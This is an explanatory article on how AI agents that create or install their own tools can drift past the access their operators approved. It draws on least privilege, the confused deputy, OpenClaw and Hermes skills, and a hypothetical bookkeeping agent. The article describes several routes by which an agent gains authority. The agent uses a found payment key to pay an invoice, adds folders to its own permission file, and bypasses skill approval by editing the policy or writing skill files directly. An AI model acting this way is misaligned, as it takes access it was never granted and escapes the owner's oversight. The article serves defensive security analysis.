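# Risks of AI agents that create their own tools and gain new access, such as to financial accounts

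## Agents, tools and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through another program (a tool), reads the result and chooses again. Some agents can also write new tools, or install ones that other people wrote, and keep them for later jobs. An operator may therefore approve one set of tools and find a few weeks later that the agent can do things the approval didn't cover.

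Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call the general problem tool-set drift. Their example is an agent with approval to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. This can happen without the agent doing anything, for example when an administrator connects another service or the company that runs a tool changes it. The old approval is then out of date. Agents can also cause drift themselves by making or installing tools in the middle of a job, with no administrator involved. The same reasoning applies to bank accounts, email, customer records and a company's servers.

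### The parts of an agent

For years, people disagreed about what "agent" meant. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls gathering 211 definitions on Twitter. He settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition leaves out long-term memory and independence, which other people want included, but it has the advantage of describing something one can find in the code.

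A language model by itself only produces text. A second program, which engineers call the harness, connects it to tools. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a short description. If the model's output contains a request for a tool in a format the harness recognises, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces more output, which may include another tool request, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or some stopping condition ends the run.

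A tool is any program or service that the agent can call in this way, such as a web search, a database query, a browser or a command line on which the agent can run code. Surapani and colleagues count every call that makes a system outside the model read, write, compute or send something as tool use, so opening a file and paying an invoice both qualify. Many tools are now available to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The same review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions rather than look things up.

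Since the model only proposes a tool call, other software could always refuse it before it runs. Surapani and colleagues base their whole analysis on this opportunity to refuse. They treat the model's choice to call a tool as only one input to the decision about permission, because they consider language models unreliable judges of what they may do.

To act on an outside system, a tool usually needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that the system accepts as proof of a right to act. The simplest kind is a key for an application programming interface (API), the part of a service that other programs call. An API key is a string of characters that the service issues for use in a customer's programs. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and the service cannot tell the program the customer intended from a hijacked one. OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people let one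 app use their account with another, offers more control. Its tokens can expire, and they carry a scope, such as permission to send email, but that scope does not specify the recipients or the task.

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action. An agent can present a valid token and still not be authorized to take its next action on its user's behalf.

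A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. The idea goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described how to make one computer behave as several, with each program confined to its own stretch of memory. A hardware register held the lowest address the program could use and the number of locations beyond it, and the hardware checked every memory reference against those two values. The program could do anything within these limits but could not change them, because only a supervisor program had the right to load the register. Modern sandboxes are far more elaborate, but they also depend on keeping the limits where the confined program cannot edit them.

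Some popular agents have no such limit. According to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), programs such as OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw, which people install on their own machines, run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning authority a program has merely because of where it runs.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, chooses its tools, supplies its credentials and sets its permissions. The user is the person on whose behalf it acts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise distinguishes operators who build products on its models from the end users of those products. The operator and the user are usually the same person on a home laptop but not in a company, where a user may ask for something the operator forbids, or an operator may connect tools that a particular user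 has no right to use. In the second case, the agent can become what the security literature calls a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Writing about AI risk uses the word "capability" for two different things, often without warning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, has a passage on emergent capabilities: things that a system turns out to be able to do although its designers never programmed them. That is capability as competence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), on the other hand, asks that an agent's capabilities be "scoped to the minimum necessary" for its current task. That is capability as access, and an operator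 can change it in a settings menu. (Saltzer and Schroeder use the word in a still narrower sense, for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object.)

An agent's competence, or ability, is separate from its access, which is its permission or authority to act. A model may be able to write a program that sends a bank transfer but unable to make the transfer, because it has no credential that the bank accepts. A crude ten-line script can empty an account if somebody has pasted the right key into it. Withdrawing the key does not reduce the model's ability, and training a better model does not by itself give it access to any account.

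Permission also differs from authority, which matters a good deal for agents that create their own tools or gain new access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one folder. An agent's effective authority is wider and includes every operation that the agent can bring about at a given time, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

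Their running example is a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Suppose the user gives it an older type of access token, with a scope that covers code repositories in general. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can open. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository, but the token also gives it all the other tools and repositories.

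*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a simpler measure of authority and treats the set of tools that the model can see as the agent's standing authority. This seems a fair approximation for a closed list of tools that each do one fixed thing. It gets worse as the tools get more general, and a tool that runs arbitrary code is about as general as a tool can be. The broader definition, which counts the credentials the agent can reach, is harder to apply but safer to reason with.

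### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, the standard advice on how much authority to grant, also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and they compared the principle to the military rule of need-to-know.

Their main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. They also argued that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes mistaken or improper use of a privilege less likely. If someone does misuse a privilege, least privilege also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine, because fewer programs held that privilege.

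Backup accounts are an example of least privilege in ordinary computing. A company may create an account whose only job is to copy files to a second disk every night. The account can run the backup program but cannot install software, so a thief who steals its password can do what the backup program does but cannot put a new program on the machine. The principle can still leave an account with a lot of access, since a backup account has to read nearly everything to do its job.

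Another of the eight design principles in the 1975 paper, fail-safe defaults, also bears closely on agents. It means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Someone who leaves an item off a list of permissions hears about it quickly, because a legitimate user cannot get in, but someone who leaves an item off a list of prohibitions may never find out, because the system goes on working. A list of prohibitions looks especially weak for agents that write their own programs, because its author would have to foresee programs that do not exist yet.

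Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because somebody's authority may have changed since then. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same fault in agents. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow". In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then approve payments.

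Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves a careful second look, after which the designers may decide that the breach is harmless. Practice falls far short of least privilege. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. The first figure comes from a company and the second from a single platform, so neither is an estimate for computing as a whole. They suggest, however, that operators often introduce agents into systems where accounts and programs already have far more authority than they need.

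The principle is also harder to apply to agents because their jobs are harder to define in advance. The backup account has the same job every night, so someone can write down beforehand what it needs. A user who tells an agent to triage some support tickets has stated a goal, and the model works out the operations as it goes along. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a fixed set of permissions large enough for all of a general-purpose agent's tasks will often exceed what any one of them requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends that the limits follow the current task as it develops, with explicit authorisation for each extension of access.

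Saltzer and Schroeder had already seen the difficulty with permissions that change during the work. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever get at file X, they explained, one must check more than O'Hara's present permissions. One must also check whether O'Hara can change the permissions on the file, then whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change them, and so on. They wrote that protection systems become much more complex when executing programs can ask for such changes. In their 2026 guidance, the six agencies recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. This advice is sound but incomplete, because an agent that never touches its permissions may still gain access by writing a program, installing one or coming across a credential. Any check of what an agent could get at has to cover those routes as well.

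### A bookkeeping agent

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small firm sets up an agent to help with the books. She lets it read one folder, which holds the firm's bank statements, receipts and invoices. She also lets it run code, so that it can sort thousands of entries quickly, and use the internet, so that it can look up suppliers it can't identify. In January the office manager asks the agent to sort last year's spending into categories.

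The folder also holds an old settings file that contains a key to the firm's account with a payment service. A contractor left the file there years ago, along with an invoicing program the firm no longer uses. The owner has forgotten about the file, and the office manager never knew it existed.

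## How agents make new tools while they run

The bookkeeping agent can read files, run code and search the web, but it has no tool for the bank's statements, which put the date, payee and amount of each transaction on a single line of text. It writes a short program that splits each line into columns, tests it on the March statement, and compares the total with the change in the bank balance. They differ because the program counted two refunds as payments. The agent corrects the mistake and runs the program again, and the figures match.

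Once the office manager has the sorted spending, the agent can delete the program or, if the operator has given it somewhere to keep tools, save it with a name, a one-sentence description and instructions for running it. When the office manager asks for January's spending in February, the harness finds the description and adds it to the text the model reads. The model then calls the program without writing it again.

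This is runtime tool creation: the agent writes a new tool during its work, after the operator has set it up.

### The cycle and its notation

According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), some agents write a new tool only when their existing tools fail at the current task, while others explore on their own and collect tools before any task needs them. The survey also cautions that new tools need validation and documentation, since a growing collection can otherwise make an agent more brittle.

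Agents can make new tools quickly. In the method from *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the model writes a Python function and a schema (a machine-readable list of the function's inputs) in one pass, then calls the function and uses the result to write an answer. This takes about three model calls in total. The model makes a new tool for each problem, so it doesn't need a library of saved tools.

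An agent with a library of tools has to find the right one for its task. According to Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *EVOMAL*, coding agents usually rely on software that turns the task and the stored tools' descriptions into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then retrieves the few tools whose numbers are closest to the task's. The agent reuses one of them or writes a new one, which is added to the library. A cruder design, which *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* includes in a comparison, puts the entire library into the prompt and trims it when it grows too long.

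Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, give the cycle a compact notation. They write a tool as a triple:

$$\mathbf{t} = (d, f, \pi)$$

Here $d$ is a plain-language description, $f$ is the implementation (the code that runs), and $\pi$ is the protocol the agent uses to call the code, such as MCP or a direct command. For the bookkeeping agent's program, $d$ is the sentence about splitting bank statements into columns, $f$ is the program itself, and $\pi$ is a command followed by a file name.

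The tool library then changes according to this rule:

$$\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \Phi(\mathcal{T}_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

$\mathcal{T}_t$ is the library at step $t$. (The bold $\mathbf{t}$ above stands for a tool.) The trajectory $\tau_t$ records what the agent observed and did during that step, and what resulted. The feedback $r_t$ may be a numerical score, a written criticism or the outcome of the task. The update rule $\Phi$ produces the next library, $\mathcal{T}_{t+1}$, from the old library, the trajectory and the feedback.

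Lin and colleagues divide $\Phi$ into four operations:

- **Create** writes a new tool to meet a task's requirements.
- **Select** retrieves the tool in the library that best fits the task.
- **Refine** changes a tool's description or code in response to feedback.
- **Reuse** calls a tool from earlier work on a new task.

The bookkeeping agent created its program in January, then selected and reused it in February. If the bank adds a currency column in June, the agent will have to refine the program. The library changes only when the agent creates or refines a tool, but selecting and reusing a tool produces the trajectory and feedback that the agent uses for the next change.

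The triple does not record which files or accounts $f$ may touch, and the equation has no step at which anyone approves the new library. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds an approval step by splitting each update in two. Experience first produces a candidate version of the agent, with new tools or other changes. The candidate then replaces the current agent only if it passes an acceptance step. Products differ greatly in who or what decides whether to accept it.

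### Four ways an agent extends itself

Discussions of agents that extend themselves often don't distinguish between writing a throwaway script, saving a tool to a library, installing an outside tool, and changing the agent's own settings.

A throwaway script serves one task. The agent writes and runs it, and the file then disappears with the sandbox or sits unused in a temporary folder. Coding agents do this routinely. Under the definition that Zhou and colleagues use, such a script doesn't change the agent, because the agent never uses it again. The script's effects can still last, for example if it sends an email.

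An agent can call a tool saved in its library weeks later, for a task largely unrelated to the one that prompted it. Researchers disagree on which agents count as "self-evolving". Lin and colleagues use the term only for agents whose changes carry over between sessions and don't need a person's approval each time. Zhou and colleagues also count reuse within one long task, and they allow for human approval.

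An agent can get an outside tool or skill by searching a public source such as GitHub and installing a package that seems to do the job. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies this separately from tool creation because the agent has to judge code it did not write. The two can overlap. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent may read a stored skill from another author and reproduce part of it in a new skill, under a name the agent chose.

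When an agent changes its own settings or permission rules, it is doing something different from making a tool, even if it edits a text file in the usual way to do so. It might widen the sandbox, for example, or turn off a prompt that asks the user for approval. Lin and colleagues classify changes to sandbox boundaries and permission models as "self-design", separate from tool making. The six agencies' advice against letting agents modify their own privileges applies only to such changes.

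### From Voyager to Live-SWE-agent

The idea of a growing library goes back to Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft. It wrote small JavaScript programs for tasks in the game, stored them as skills and reused them later. In CREATOR, from the same year, the model first wrote a general tool for a type of problem and then applied it in a separate step. Alita, in 2025, produced new tools as MCP services on demand. In principle, any application that supports MCP can use such a tool, so it need not stay with the agent that made it.

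*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a software-repair agent needs little machinery to create tools. The agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives a model only a command line. Xia and colleagues left the program's loop alone and changed only the text the model reads. The opening prompt includes instructions for making a tool, which can be any script the agent can run, and a note that the tool need not be general. After every step, the model receives a short request to look back over its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

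Many of the resulting tools are mundane. One edits a file and prints a warning if the text it should replace isn't there. The standard command, sed, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent that relies on it may treat a fault as fixed when it is still there. Another script searches code, skips irrelevant folders and stops after 20 matches, which keeps the model's input short. Others are very specific. One of the faults involved MARC files, a format for library catalogue records, so an agent wrote a script to display their contents.

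Xia and colleagues explain that the agent doesn't make all its tools at the start because the tools it needs often become clear only after it has worked on the problem for a while, and because it may revise a tool several times.

Live-SWE-agent keeps nothing after it finishes a task, although its developers suggest saving useful scripts as skills in future versions. The loop has no step for a person to approve scripts, so the agent can run whatever it writes, up to a default limit of 250 steps and three dollars per problem. But the agent has a command line from the start, so the scripts mostly make its existing access more convenient to use.

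### How OpenClaw and Hermes keep skills

OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source agents that people run for everyday work, save what they write as skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. A skill can therefore contain only advice, or it can include a program. It does nothing until a harness loads its instructions and gives the agent access to its files.

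In OpenClaw, the agent drafts skills through a built-in tool called Skill Workshop. If a user asks it to make a weekly inbox routine reusable, for example, the agent writes a proposal. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation, the proposal starts as "pending", and agents must not create or change proposal files outside Skill Workshop, such as through the command line. The user can ask for revisions, reject the proposal or apply it, and only an applied proposal becomes a working skill. If the agent itself tries to apply one, OpenClaw shows the user an approval prompt by default.

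An operator can remove that prompt by changing the approval policy from "pending" to "auto", which lets the agent apply its own proposals. OpenClaw recommends this only for trusted environments. A separate setting, off by default in OpenClaw's published configuration, lets the program draft proposals without a request from the user. An agent that could edit the approval policy could approve its own skills from then on.

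The review also depends on the agent using the workshop. OpenClaw's *Creating skills* guide recommends proposals "instead of writing `SKILL.md` directly" when an operator wants to check a skill before it goes live, which implies that the agent can write the file directly. Blocking the agent's write access to the folder would be stronger protection than a rule in the documentation.

Once a day, OpenClaw checks how often the workshop's applied skills have been used. It marks a skill as stale after 30 days without use and archives it after 90. New sessions don't load archived skills, but the files stay where they were on disk. Skills written by hand are exempt. Archiving is a partial exception to the claim by Lin and colleagues that tool libraries only grow.

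OpenClaw changes quickly, and its documentation differs between editions. An earlier edition, *Skill workshop plugin*, describes the whole feature as experimental and disabled by default. Another edition describes reviews that change or create skills and then post a notice with an Undo button, which would put the human check after the change. Lin and colleagues, who ran attack tests on OpenClaw and Hermes, describe OpenClaw as gaining new capabilities only through explicit installation, which doesn't match the Skill Workshop pages either. An operator would have to check the version and settings in use.

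Hermes, made by Nous Research, gives the agent more freedom. The company's *Hermes Agent* overview advertises a "closed learning loop" in which the agent creates skills on its own and improves them during use. The agent tends to create skills after finishing a complex task, according to CodeCut's hands-on trial, *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*. A component called the Curator tracks how often the agent uses each skill, archives stale ones and suggests merging those that overlap.

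Hermes keeps the skills it writes in the same main folder as skills that came with the program and skills the user installed from a public hub. Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation states that "the agent can modify or delete any skill". The operator can also have Hermes use skills in other folders, such as one shared by a team. Nous Research explains that when the agent edits a skill in one of those folders, it changes the file in place. One person's agent could therefore change a skill for every colleague who uses the folder.

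By default, nobody has to approve the skills that Hermes writes. Lin and colleagues found that Hermes runs a security scan on skills from the hub, but scans skills the agent writes only if the operator turns that check on. According to the website gmagazine, which is a weak source on its own, another setting holds each new skill for human review and is also off by default.

### What tool creation gains

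Operators accept these uncertainties because tool creation can get more work done for little money. Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent with plain mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The share of problems solved rose from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini each gained a little over three percentage points. The average cost per problem rose from 56 to 68 cents with Claude but fell by a cent with GPT-5, because some scripts replaced long series of commands.

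The change to the prompt led to 16 to 24 more solved problems out of 500. The Darwin-Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code over a long series of trials, costs far more, at about 22,000 dollars for a single run. On a subset of 60 problems, it solved 53.3%, while Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for an agent with hand-made tools and close to 7,000 lines of code.

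In a smaller experiment, on 50 problems with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the gain came from the reminder after each step. The agent solved 62% of the problems without tool creation, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned it, and 76% with the reminder. But that 14-point gain is only seven problems, and the same model gained only 4.8 points on the full set, so the choice of problems probably accounts for part of the difference.

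Weak models can do worse when they try to make tools. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 problems. The model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Results from web browsing are less encouraging. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that human-written tools consistently helped agents use websites, but model-written tools mainly helped models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. For stronger models, the benefit was small, inconsistent or negative. This contrasts with Live-SWE-agent, where strong models gained from tools they had made for themselves. Part of the difference may be that Live-SWE-agent started with a bare command line, which left a lot of room for improvement.

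Researchers have compared agents that have no stored skills, skills they wrote themselves, and skills people wrote. Li and colleagues compared them on 87 tasks in their benchmark, SkillsBench, from fields such as science, finance and office work. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They tested self-written skills on three of those combinations, and in each the agent did worse than with no skills. The table also includes two later experiments, in which self-written skills made little difference.

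| Test | Without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| SkillsBench, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| SkillsBench, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |
| SkillsBench, Codex with GPT-6 Luna, from *Skill∞* (2026) | 45.5% | −2.6 points | +10.9 points |
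| Financial workflows, mean score, from *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) | 0.366 | +0.005 | +0.162 |

Li and colleagues looked through the records of the failed attempts and found several causes. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written. Sometimes writing the skill took effort away from the task, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence. *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier round of the benchmark found an average loss of only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm seems to depend heavily on the models and the set-up.

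The financial experiment is the closest to the bookkeeping case. Across 5,280 evaluations per condition, self-written skills had no clear overall effect (95% confidence interval −0.002 to +0.011), but they produced a small gain of 0.034 in risk management. Human-written skills helped most when they contained already validated solvers, which suggests that the firm's owner might benefit more from one good program written by an accountant than from a folder of programs written by the agent.

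SkillsBench has faults. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, examined its source code and reanalysed 7,554 public trials. They found three tasks with grading or definition problems and four whose skill folders held only placeholders. One harness had added 48 built-in skills to most of its runs. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no individual task showed a statistically significant loss from skills. This weakens claims that skills harm particular tasks, but it doesn't show that self-written skills help.

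SkillsBench is also a hard test of self-written skills because the agent must write its skill before attempting the task. Live-SWE-agent, by contrast, makes a tool after running into a problem, and Hermes saves a skill after solving one. Repeated revision also seems to help. The method in *Skill∞*, which starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically over many rounds, reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills in the same experiment. Models can therefore produce useful skills, but writing them in a single attempt before the work begins appears to be a poor method.

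This evidence doesn't settle whether an agent gets better at its job by building up a library of tools over months. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, so its results only measure how much they help within that task. Zhou and colleagues argue that showing lasting improvement would require comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of its earlier version on later tasks, under the same conditions. They found that most evaluations still score agents one task at a time.

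## When a new tool gives an agent new power

The program that the bookkeeping agent wrote in January let the agent do something new but gave it no new access. The program read files in a folder that the agent could already read. When an agent runs a program, the operating system starts a process (a running copy of the program), which normally gets the same access as whatever started it. The program then can't open any file that the agent couldn't open, however good the code is.

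An operator who set the permissions correctly at the start can ignore the bank-statement program, but not every tool the agent makes afterwards. The reasons come mostly from older work on operating systems, which dealt with programs far simpler than a language model.

### Ambient authority

Most desktop systems base a program's permissions on who started it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and perhaps save a file. On the systems of the time, the game ran with all of the player's permissions, so it could also have searched the player's email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

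*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. To open a file, a Unix program gives the system the file's name and presents no credential. The system checks the file's permissions against the account the program runs under, then allows or refuses the request.

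A program can copy a file without needing all of the user's authority, as two Unix commands show. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the command line passes two file names to the program cp, which then has to open the files itself, so cp needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command line opens the two files and passes them to the program cat. Cat still runs with all of the user's authority, but Miller and Shapiro point out that it doesn't need that authority for this job.

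The bookkeeping agent's program resembles cp because the agent runs it by typing a command and a file name. If someone gave the program the name of the old settings file, it would open that file too and try to sort the contents into columns.

In the design that Miller and Shapiro prefer, a new program starts with only the references its creator gives it, and each reference both identifies a thing and grants access to it. An agent on such a system could give its new tool only the March statement. On an ordinary computer, the tool gets the whole account by default, and someone has to remove the access it doesn't need. Goel finds in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that many of the risks of agents in the cloud come from ambient authority and over-privileged tools rather than from new kinds of software flaw.

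### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes a kind of accident that got its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The story, which Hardy describes as nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. The compiler kept these statistics in a file called STAT in its own directory, and the staff gave it a licence to write any file in that directory so that it could write to STAT.

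The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was allowed to overwrite BILL, although the customer was not. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and couldn't indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. His own solution was for the customer to give the compiler a capability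 (here meaning an unforgeable ticket) for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler would hold a separate capability for STAT.

Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when someone wrote it. It became wrong later, when the staff gave the compiler its licence. Tools in an agent's library can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent tests a tool with the permissions it has in January, then saves it. If the operator connects another folder or an email account in April, every saved tool that runs in the same process can now reach it, even though the tool's code hasn't changed.

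Agents can easily become confused deputies. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Suppose the owner of the small firm doesn't want the office manager to know what colleagues earn, and the office manager asks the agent for a list of all payments above 3,000 dollars, by payee. The agent is allowed to read the bank statements, which include the salaries, so it reveals them to the office manager just by doing what it was asked, without any attack.

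### Permission and authority

The salary list also shows why permission is a poor guide to what someone can find out, since the office manager never had permission to open the statements. Miller and Shapiro describe the same arrangement with two users, Alice and Bob, and a Unix file called `/etc/passwd`. Alice has permission to read the file and to send Bob messages. Bob does not have permission to read the file, but if Alice sends him copies of the text, he has the authority to read it. His authority depends on Alice's permissions and on how she behaves.

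Miller and Shapiro say that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires the least permission or the least authority, and that the difference is enormous. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of the two terms.

An analyst can estimate authority from permissions alone by assuming that every program will do the worst it can. This estimate can reliably rule out some outcomes, but it shows only that the others might be possible. An analyst who knows how some of the programs behave can often rule out more. For example, if Alice is a simple program that reads a password file but only ever sends Bob the number of lines in it, Bob will not learn the passwords.

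The tools an agent writes for itself are the parts of the system whose behaviour matters most, but nobody can read them before they exist, and the model's past behaviour is weak evidence of what they will do. The cautious approach is to assume the worst of everything the agent writes and to rely on known behaviour only for the fixed programs around the agent, such as a gateway that refuses payments above a certain amount.

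### Four ways an agent's power grows

A program that an agent writes can give the agent new power in four ways. The program can use access that the agent already had but that none of its listed tools used. It can also combine tools that are harmless separately, obtain a new credential, or change the rules that limit the agent. The bookkeeping agent could do all four without intending to misbehave.

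Whether an agent has access it hasn't yet used depends on where the owner's limit is enforced. Suppose the harness enforces the one-folder limit inside the file-reading tool, which rejects any name outside the folder, while the code-running tool starts programs under the owner's account. The agent's programs can then open every file the owner can, including her private correspondence. A program that can download a web page can usually upload a file too. Her settings screen lists no tool for reading the whole disk or sending documents away, so the first script that does either will look like a new power, even though the agent could do both from the first day.

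Combining permitted actions can cause problems even if every limit works as the owner intended. Suppose the agent is allowed to read the firm's bank statements and search the web. If it can't identify a payee, it might copy the whole line from the statement, including the account number, into a search on some website, giving the firm's banking details to whoever runs the site.

*Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) gives a formal rule for this, called "pass". If *y* can read *z* and write to *x*, then *x* can in effect read *z*, even though *x* has gained no new access right. If *y* is the agent, *z* the statements and *x* the website, then the website can in effect read the statements. A review of the firm's permissions would find nothing new, because the website still has no permission to open any of the firm's files.

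The risk labels that some researchers attach to tools can miss this. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* labels each tool as low, medium or high risk and hides the riskier ones until the agent needs them and has authorization. It acknowledges that a tool may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with others, which labels on single tools do not capture. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions is one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

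A new credential works differently, because it changes what somebody else's computer will let the agent do. In February the office manager asks the agent to find out why a supplier's invoice from last year is still unpaid. The agent searches the folder, opens the contractor's old settings file and finds the key to the payment service. The service would previously have rejected any request from the agent, but now the agent can write a ten-line program that includes the key, and the service will accept the program's requests. If the office manager then writes "please settle it", the agent may pay the invoice, using authority that belongs to the owner and that neither the office manager nor the agent knew the agent had.

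The agent needed only permission to read. In the systems that Miller and Shapiro favour, the operating system keeps references separate from ordinary data, so a program can't acquire access by reading. An API key is ordinary data, and Miller and colleagues explain that when a credential is a plain string of bits, a system can't distinguish transferring access from transferring information. Permission to read a file therefore also gives access to whatever the keys in that file unlock, and the folder's permission settings don't show this.

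This could also be classed as unused access. Parkinson and colleagues' definition of effective authority includes the credentials an agent can reach, and by that definition the bookkeeping agent could pay suppliers from the day the owner connected the folder. The distinction still helps an operator, because the owner can discover unused access by examining her own computer but has to ask the company that issued a key what it opens. An agent with internet access may also obtain credentials that didn't exist before, for instance by registering for an account with a service that lets programs sign up.

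Saving a tool can make such a gain last. If the agent pastes the key into its payment program and keeps the program in its library, deleting the contractor's file removes only one of the two copies. Lin and colleagues note that tools an agent makes for itself have no outside audit trail. To end the access, the owner needs to cancel the key at the payment service, which makes every copy useless.

Lastly, an agent may change the rules that limit it. Agent programs on personal computers often keep their settings in ordinary text files. Suppose one of these files, stored under the owner's account, lists the folders that the bookkeeping agent may read. A script fails because some receipts are in a folder that isn't listed. The agent looks for the cause, finds the list and adds the folder, much as it would fix any other configuration error. It has now given itself access to that folder, and it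 can add others just as easily.

Lin and colleagues argue that an agent that can redesign itself can also optimise its own permission checks and isolation boundaries. If the agent's limits are kept in a text file that its own scripts can edit, they have none of the protection that the hardware described by Saltzer and Schroeder gave to a program's limits.

### Approving a list of tools

Operators usually approve an agent's tools from a list. This works tolerably well if each tool does one fixed thing, such as looking up an exchange rate. Even then the list doesn't show what the tools can do together, and the number of combinations grows fast. An agent with $n$ tools can call them in

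$$n^k$$

different sequences of length $k$, because it has $n$ choices at each of the $k$ steps and may repeat itself. With 20 tools and five steps, that makes $20^5$, or 3,200,000 sequences. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need 37 days without sleep. If the agent then makes one more tool, the number rises to $21^5$, or 4,084,101. The one new tool has added 884,101 sequences, and it appears in every one of them.

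These numbers measure the work of checking every sequence individually, not the danger. Most of the sequences are pointless, and a reviewer can rule out many at once with a condition such as "never send anything to the internet after reading the bank statements". But a list of approved tools contains no such conditions on where information may go.

The operator learns much less from the list of tools once one of them runs arbitrary code. Such a tool takes a whole program as its input, whereas an exchange-rate tool takes only a pair of currencies. A single call can read a thousand files, compress them and send them elsewhere, and the log will show only that the agent used one approved tool once. The operator has to check what the tool's process can access, because that won't be clear from the tool's name and description.

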